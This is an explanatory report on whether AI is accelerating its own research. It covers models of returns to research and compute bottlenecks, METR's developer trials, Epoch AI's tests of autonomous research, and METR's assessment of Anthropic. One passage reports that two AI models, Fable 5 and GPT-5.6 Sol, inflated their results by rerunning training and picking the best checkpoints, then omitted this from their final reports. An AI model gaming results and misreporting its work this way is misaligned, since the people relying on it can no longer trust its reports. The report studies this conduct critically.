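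The model makes Chalmers's third premise more precise. Research ability grows in proportion to efficiency, much as he assumed, but this doesn't produce a runaway if ideas get harder to find faster than research ability grows. His conclusion doesn't need a runaway, though, since he claimed only that far more intelligent AI would follow within decades. With r at 0.7, efficiency would still grow a thousandfold in about four and a half years. Forethought estimates that the first year of this "fizzle" might match the yearly progress of today's leading systems, even though today's progress also relies on more and better chips.

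### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in human effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, Forethought very roughly estimates that typical algorithms have improved by 28% a year while the number of programming jobs and computer science degrees has grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4.

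The table compares estimates by Erdil and colleagues with newer ones from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The ranges use slightly different confidence levels.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Estimated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
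| Linear programming | 1.1 | Includes 1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Includes 1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | Includes 1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

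The chess estimate has the best data. Stockfish's developers measure how much each change improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the amount of extra computing that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing papers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* therefore gives the chess result more weight and calls it weak evidence against a runaway.

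Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The feedback loop depends on how efficiently companies can run AI researchers, but the image-recognition figure measures the computing needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. Language models are the most relevant field, but the measures of research effort for them are poor. Counting papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields, and counting staff at AI companies leaves out university research.

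An even bigger problem is that nobody knows how fast language-model software is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from about threefold to tenfold a year. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, r would be about 1.3 if software improves threefold a year and about 2.7 if it improves tenfold.

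The value of r could also be far lower. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that improvements from 2012 to 2023 made language models 6,930 times as efficient at the largest scales, but only a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that work equally well at any scale. The rest depended on models getting bigger. If only the 2.6-fold gain counts, software improved by 9% a year and r is about 0.1.

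Forethought's best guess was initially that r is between 1 and 4. Eth and Davidson reached this partly by raising the measured estimates, because those leave out new abilities and many improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was also growing during past software progress. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values above and below the threshold.

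Even so, software research seems to have much higher returns than research in general. For the American economy as a whole, Epoch AI cites an estimated r of 0.32 and got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. An r near 1 is therefore unusual, and a small change in it could decide whether progress speeds up or fades.

### When experiments need more computing power

So far, the model assumes that research effort is just the work of researchers. AI companies also test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include it by defining research effort as

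F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for experiments, L is labour by people or AI, and γ sets the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, enough careful thought can make up for missing experiments, but if it is below 1, researchers increasingly have to wait for experimental results.

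Suppose compute is fixed and has the same weight as labour. Research effort then rises as follows:

| Increase in labour | Effort if labour replaces compute well (σ = 2) | Effort if it replaces compute poorly (σ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 1.46-fold | 1.33-fold |
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 30-fold | 1.98-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 266-fold | Just under 2-fold |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2-fold |

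The cap can stop a runaway even when r is 3 and λ is 1. If labour is a poor substitute for compute and grows in proportion to efficiency, progress is never more than 6% faster than at the start. By the time efficiency has risen eightfold, effort is 1.8 times as high but ideas are twice as hard to find, so progress is slower than at the start. If labour is a good substitute, progress at the same point is 83% faster than at the start and still accelerating.

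When σ is above 1, the condition for a runaway is still that r exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the weight must exceed 1, so r must be above 2 if the weights are equal. When σ is below 1, a runaway requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused a runaway too.

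A σ below 1 caps effort, but the cap can be high. With equal weights, it is 2-fold at a σ of 0.5, 16-fold at 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9. A company could make enormous progress before reaching a 512-fold cap.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies bought far more compute per researcher, as would be expected if they could easily replace researchers with compute. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

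But the best models also grew much larger, so companies may have needed the extra compute just to keep running experiments of a relevant size. When Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of experiments near the size of the best models, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

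Both results rest on only 27 yearly observations, and several variables are partly guesses. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, even though the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

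The higher estimate isn't secure either, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They consider the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and, with equal weights, would cap research effort at roughly 300 times its starting level. We therefore can't tell from the data whether a compute bottleneck would be tight, loose or absent.

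Forethought argues that companies could work around a shortage of compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Better algorithms don't remove the compute bottleneck if researchers must keep testing ideas at the scale of the latest models. They might let researchers train an old model on a laptop, but companies also use them to train better models with all their compute, so a test at the latest scale takes as much compute as before. Small experiments help more, but researchers already rely on them. If researchers could always extrapolate from models a thousandth the size of the latest ones, but no smaller, progress could go further before compute limited it, but the limit would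 remain. To avoid the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

Training time is a less serious obstacle because it would probably delay runaway progress rather than prevent it. If each generation of models takes months to train, progress can't accelerate smoothly, but developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain lets them train in a third of the time with ten times as much effective compute.

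### Feedback while people still do part of the work

Forethought's model and Whitfill and Wu's model both start when AI can do all the research, so they assume Chalmers's first premise, that people will build human-level AI, at least for research. Tadepalli instead models partial automation. He objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best researcher in the field. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

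AI must quickly come to need less compute per task and take on more tasks. If it needs less compute but can't take on new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If it takes on more tasks without needing less compute for each, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more work.

Tadepalli estimated the growth in the share of tasks from METR's time horizons. Given how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon would let AI do about 60% of the work that still required a person. This puts the return to capability at 3.45, above the threshold of 1, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The return to efficiency is only 1.07. In simulations covering the uncertainty in both returns, a runaway occurred 49% of the time, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of a runaway.

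The 60% figure is probably too high for research as a whole, because it comes from software tasks and AI is much weaker at work that needs judgement. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Both problems make a runaway look more likely than it is. However, the model also excludes the possibility that AI with far better judgement than people could cause a runaway, which makes one look less likely.

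Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough. They assumed that r is 1, so research effort must double whenever software efficiency doubles. A doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. Each point would therefore have to increase research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per index point. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers compared this gain with the 16-point rise in the index from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to another newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise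 research effort by nearly half, well short of the required doubling.

The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate and covers only part of the work of research, which suggests that the feedback was even weaker. But 9% is an average, and AI's contribution was growing. If nearly all the gain came in the last eight points, it would average about 19% per point over those eight, above the threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on r. It would be about 31% if r were 0.5 and 8% if r were 2, in which case the 9% average would already exceed it. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) describes the calculation as a loose first draft and doesn't rule out a large acceleration.

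Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow version in which AI keeps getting better at optimizing algorithms but improves much less at other work. Chalmers anticipated this problem, pointing out that any ability could start an explosion if having more of it made AI better at creating systems with that ability, but that the explosion would matter only if other abilities rose too. The models mostly assume that other abilities would rise.

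### The cases for a runaway and for a bottleneck

The case for runaway progress is that software research has unusually high returns and AI could supply an enormous amount of labour. Forethought calculated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected the number to reach millions within a few years. Even if each copy were much less productive than a person, their combined output would soon exceed that of any AI company's human workforce.

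Companies would also keep getting more chips. AI could help design better ones, and revenue from AI could pay for more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that feedback through software could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in a simple simulation, where full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere in the economy produced a singularity within six years.

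These extra loops make a runaway more likely, but also slower. Companies can change software in days, while a chip factory takes years to build. The six-year figure also depends on assumptions about returns to research in many industries, where the evidence is no better than for AI.

The case for a compute bottleneck is that nobody has seen software improve quickly for long unless compute was also growing. Gundlach's results suggest that many of the best ideas were valuable because models were getting larger. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might find plenty of good algorithms for models too large to train. However, researchers may have looked for ideas that help larger models because they expected more compute, and they might find other kinds if compute were fixed.

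AI may speed up only the easiest parts of research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI to a fruit-picking robot that can reach only the low-hanging fruit. Progress jumps, then stalls until the robot can reach higher. Similarly, if two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, making one free only halves the total.

For software alone, the argument that bottlenecks will prevent runaway growth looks somewhat stronger than the argument against it. A single essential input that AI can't replace would be enough to prevent a runaway, which requires returns to stay high and every other obstacle to be overcome. But the evidence for a tight compute limit is weak, so an explosion based on software remains a serious possibility.

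The most useful measurement would be how much faster algorithms improve when a company greatly increases AI labour but keeps compute for experiments fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. The increase in labour would have to be large to show how well labour replaces compute. In the example with equal weights, doubling labour raises effort 1.46-fold if labour replaces compute well and 1.33-fold if it does so poorly, a difference that normal variation between teams would hide. Ten times the labour would raise effort 4.3-fold and 1.8-fold, respectively.

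Tadepalli would instead prioritize measuring how quickly leading models become cheaper to run at the same level of performance. In his simulations, knowing this would remove 45% of the uncertainty about a runaway, more than knowing everything else would. The measurement would help estimate r, but it couldn't reveal a compute bottleneck while companies keep adding chips.

Hiring ten times as many people for an experiment would be impractical, but companies can now increase their AI labour by that much. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But there was no comparison group, so the increase doesn't show how much extra progress the AI labour produced.

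## Experiments on whether AI speeds up research and programming

Only a few experiments on programming or research have randomly assigned which work is done with AI, which is necessary for a good comparison group. The best known, from 2025, found that AI slowed programmers down. METR repeated it with better AI, but so many programmers refused to work without AI that the result is weak evidence. Other experiments test whether AI can complete a research project alone. So far it can do the engineering, but the research it produces is poor.

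### METR's 2025 trial

From February to June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers of large open-source programs. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, mostly an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. If the developers had chosen, they would probably have used AI on the tasks that suited it, and those tasks might have gone quickly anyway.

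The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for this slowdown, so it may have been very small.

Even in 2025, the result applied only to a particular kind of programming. The developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average and knew things about the code that an AI couldn't easily find out. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and reading and rejecting the rest took time. A beginner, or someone starting a new program, had more to gain. The tasks were ordinary software work, such as fixing bugs and adding features, not research.

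### Why self-reported speed-ups are weak evidence

The trial's most lasting result is that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. They thought AI had cut the time by a fifth, but METR found it had added nearly a fifth, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Developers do each task only once, so they can't compare how long it takes with and without AI. Waiting for an AI is also less tiring than writing code, and easier work may feel faster.

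METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's trial, which was under way that month with different participants, found a slowdown.

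METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, and METR suspects they had the earlier trial in mind. If knowing about one study can change people's answers, the answers aren't a direct measure of their output. The respondents' answers were fairly consistent with one another, but that is weak evidence that they were accurate, because the developers in the trial also gave consistent estimates before and after the work, and both were wrong.

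Dividing the reported threefold gain by 1.5 would give a twofold gain, but the error may have changed since 2025. It could be smaller because AI now helps more, or larger because people find it hard to judge their speed when they run several AI systems at once. The same doubt applies to the gains that Anthropic's staff report.

### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks and used the same method of random assignment as the first.

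| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer estimates are compatible with no speed-up. The new developers gained less, which is odd because their projects included smaller and newer ones that should be easier for AI to navigate.

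METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

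In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to half an hour each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 12.5, a saving of 38%. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining six take 10.5 hours with AI and 12 without it, so the measured saving is only 13%.

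Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Others used agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial's estimate.

AI probably does speed up developers now, but the evidence is weaker than METR's *Progress Report* (2026) implies when it says the new data suggest a "material acceleration". That evidence is largely interviews and developers' reluctance to give up AI. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But people can prefer a tool because it saves effort, even if it doesn't save them time, and developers also believed that AI was saving them time in early 2025.

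### Comparing two models on the same task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids several of these problems. Participants were randomly assigned to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They all had the same task, so nobody could keep tasks that suited AI out of the experiment. Each had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further, run as fast as possible.

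People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is a large gain for two models that came out within about half a year of each other.

The pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much faster either model makes people than working alone. If Opus 4.6 had doubled their speed on this task, for example, Fable 5 would have made them 3.6 times as fast. The result also doesn't mean that the script ended up 1.8 times as fast. If most of the improvement comes in the first few hours, one group can reach a given script speed much sooner and still finish with a script that is only slightly faster.

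This task also suits AI unusually well, because timing the result after every change gives an exact score. The speed-up would probably be smaller for deciding which model to train or working out why an experiment failed. But progress on this kind of task could help companies work around a shortage of compute for experiments.

### From a faster task to faster research

AI can make a task much faster without making the whole job much faster. METR distinguishes three measures of AI's benefit: how much faster people do the tasks they did before they had AI, how much faster they do the tasks they choose once they have it, and how much more valuable their work becomes.

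Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends one of them drawing a chart. If AI makes charts ten times faster to draw, the same work takes 39.1 hours, a gain of about 2%. But because charts are now so quick to make, the researcher makes 20 of them in two hours and spends the other 38 hours on everything else. That week's work would have taken 58 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to be working 45% faster. The value of the work has probably risen by between 2% and 45%, depending on how useful the extra charts are. A researcher who honestly reports a 45% gain may therefore be contributing only slightly more to the research.

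The same problem affects counts of code, including Anthropic's report of an eightfold increase.

Faster programming also leaves the rest of a researcher's work as slow as before. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and points out that benchmarks mostly test software engineering. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty such tasks and used its own judgement to rate how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

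People must also check the AI's work. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. In research, checking could take up much of the time saved. If a project takes a researcher ten days and checking an AI's attempt takes one, giving the project to the AI saves time only if it succeeds in more than one attempt in ten.

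### Inventing a training method

Success rates are easier to study by giving AI a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test at Epoch AI. Models had to invent a way of training language models that would match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, which is equivalent to running eight chips for just over two weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

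Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement over an existing method each model could achieve. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 55 would have achieved half the improvement.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and a slow method can look good because it gets more training time. The share fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the changes that the task allowed. Even this 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought almost no improvement.

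Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and picking the best. If a method's score typically varies by about a point between runs, the best of ten will usually be about a point and a half above the average, with no change to the method. Both models acknowledged this in their notes. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its final report barely mentioned the repeated runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. A company using these models for research would have to check everything they reported.

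SDPO was probably in the training data of newer models, so they no longer had to invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original score, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. A lack of ideas therefore can't be the only obstacle, since the models also had trouble getting a good idea to work.

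The test covers only one invention, which had already succeeded. Most ideas that human researchers try don't work, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of SDPO. Achieving 15% of the gain therefore doesn't mean GPT-5.6 Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher.

### Research questions without a score

Epoch AI's test still gave the models a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the characters, or "personas", that a language model can take on, and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data a model receives have changed too much for its predictions to be reliable.

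AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one at a leading language-research conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues don't consider this good evidence, because a company can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Peer review is also partly random. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Authors who have spent months on a question can judge an answer to it much better than peer reviewers can.

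Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, full web access, chips for experiments and $3,000 to spend on using the model. The authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled the authors' own.

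The agents' judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests. AI reviewers then criticized draft after draft, often for the same faults that the human authors later found. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a better approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

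This helps explain why the models in Epoch AI's test struggled even when they knew the answer. Besides the engineering needed to run an experiment, research takes judgement about whether a failed experiment means that the idea is bad or that the test was poor. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that works, and the agents may have done the same with some of their early ideas.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software to check whether the original setup had caused the agent's weaknesses. The new agent spent all its money in just over two days and showed most of the same weaknesses. It reported its negative result honestly, although the same model had concealed its repeated runs in Epoch AI's test. Having a score to beat in that test may have encouraged the concealment.

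Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The original authors had much more time and computing power than the agents, and the conference the agents were writing for rejects most human submissions too. Still, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, a slightly friendlier grader would not have changed the outcome.

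It is less clear how much the agents' failure matters for the pace of AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies resembles their open-ended questions. Much of it may consist of raising a score, as in METR's pilot or the public nanoGPT contest. If people can keep turning research problems into tasks that can be scored, AI could speed up progress a lot even if it remains bad at choosing what to study.

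### How quickly the results date

The models in METR's first trial had time horizons of about an hour or less. The best models of November 2026 can do software tasks that take a person a week, so the trial's 19% slowdown can't be used to estimate how AI affects programmers' speed now. Even the recent experiments were published after newer models had overtaken the ones they tested. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon roughly triples in six months, and many experiments take longer than that to plan, run and write up.

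Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. The same limits may have lowered Fable 5's performance in Epoch AI's test and METR's pilot. If so, both results understate the AI capabilities available to Anthropic's own researchers.

AI models' judgement has remained weak for longer than their programming. In September 2026 METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to people. The best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real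 work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors, which still didn't meet the standard for an employee.

Both groups plan to repeat the autonomous research tests to see whether AI's judgement is improving. But researchers can use each question only once or twice, because the human paper soon becomes public and the next models learn from it, as happened with SDPO. The new question may be easier or harder than the last, so a rise from 15% to 40% of the human gain could mean that AI had become better at research, or that the second invention was easier to find.

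## Evidence from inside one AI company

Experiments by outsiders can't show what a company's researchers do with AI that nobody else can use. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This estimate is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can check only part of it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

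### Eleven weeks of access

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on eleven weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's internal use of AI.

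The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released and the dates when most employees could first use them. These dates matter because a model can be helping to build its successor while the public still sees only the previous generation (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it could not repeat any of the measurements.

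METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached any conclusion. The check might have helped explain the speed-up, because moving compute from safety to capabilities would make models improve faster without any help from AI.

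### How firm is the doubling?

METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a program or a language model can grade the result. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with the estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

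Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, called AECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a reanalysis of METR's graph, the commenter dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. The earlier rate was therefore about 15 points a year, and Anthropic's scores rose roughly as much in the last year as in the previous two combined.

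The confidence interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR had to choose which models to include and make an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks varies. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration, so the index alone doesn't establish a doubling. METR also relied on evidence that it couldn't publish.

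When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a worse guide to real progress. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison. The newest models score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the estimate more uncertain.

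Critics have also asked whether the pace rose or the scores just jumped once. If the index rose 29 points in a year, it might have climbed steadily, or it might have jumped 5 points with one exceptional model and gained the other 24 steadily. In the second case, the next year would bring only 24 points.

The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation, and METR agrees that they make a lasting change more plausible. But a jump and a faster pace can occur together. dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one, which matched the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Anthropic's researchers to benefit from the new model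 made the later trend 1.69 times as steep.

These fits use few data points with wide margins of error, so they can't replace METR's estimate, though they show that someone reading the same graph can reasonably arrive at about 1.6. dprkay guesses that METR is right about the present rate, but that the pace for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5 times the old one.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

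METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which would have been the most obvious alternative explanation. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when progress first sped up.

The interviews support both views, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. A third researcher favoured an explanation that appears in the published report only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

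Hiring could explain a faster rate of progress only if Anthropic were adding researchers faster than before, or adding much better ones. The company was already growing quickly before October 2025, so the old rate included the effect of new staff. Faster growth in compute for experiments, the alternative that Tadepalli raised, is harder to dismiss.

Outsiders can check the 80% figure less than any other part of METR's assessment. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made them harder to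 check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

That is a fair reason to withhold a training method, but a less convincing reason to withhold a rough estimate of how fast algorithms have improved. Still, the redactions aren't evidence that METR is wrong. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered, and it criticized the redactions even though this could jeopardize its future access.

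### Eight times as much code

Anthropic had published its own evidence months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did in the years before AI could write most of it. Kwa worked out what this would imply about researcher uplift, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If researchers once spent half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest model gives

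uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time spent on code. The uplift is between 2.7 and 2.9 whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved most of their time to other work, and AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will now spend over 80% of their time coding, and a fivefold gain in coding speed is enough.

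The assumption about the value of a line of code is much weaker. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to about two. Wordiness can't explain the whole increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8 times that level in early 2026 and eight times by the spring.

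People also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for monitoring their other programs, and some of it is barely useful. Kwa allows for these problems and still puts the uplift at about 2.5. This estimate is reasonable given the poor data, but Anthropic could improve the data by measuring what its code does instead of how long it is.

### What staff say about their own speed

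Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly growing gains from AI in company surveys. In an early survey, heavy users reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold, according to a comment quoted in *wunan's shortform*. A few very high answers must have pulled the mean that far above the median. By March 2026 the median was fourfold. In October, staff answering informal polls with emoji reactions said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR called these polls very loose evidence.

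It is unclear what such answers mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the March figure means Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt, who wrote the post, considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

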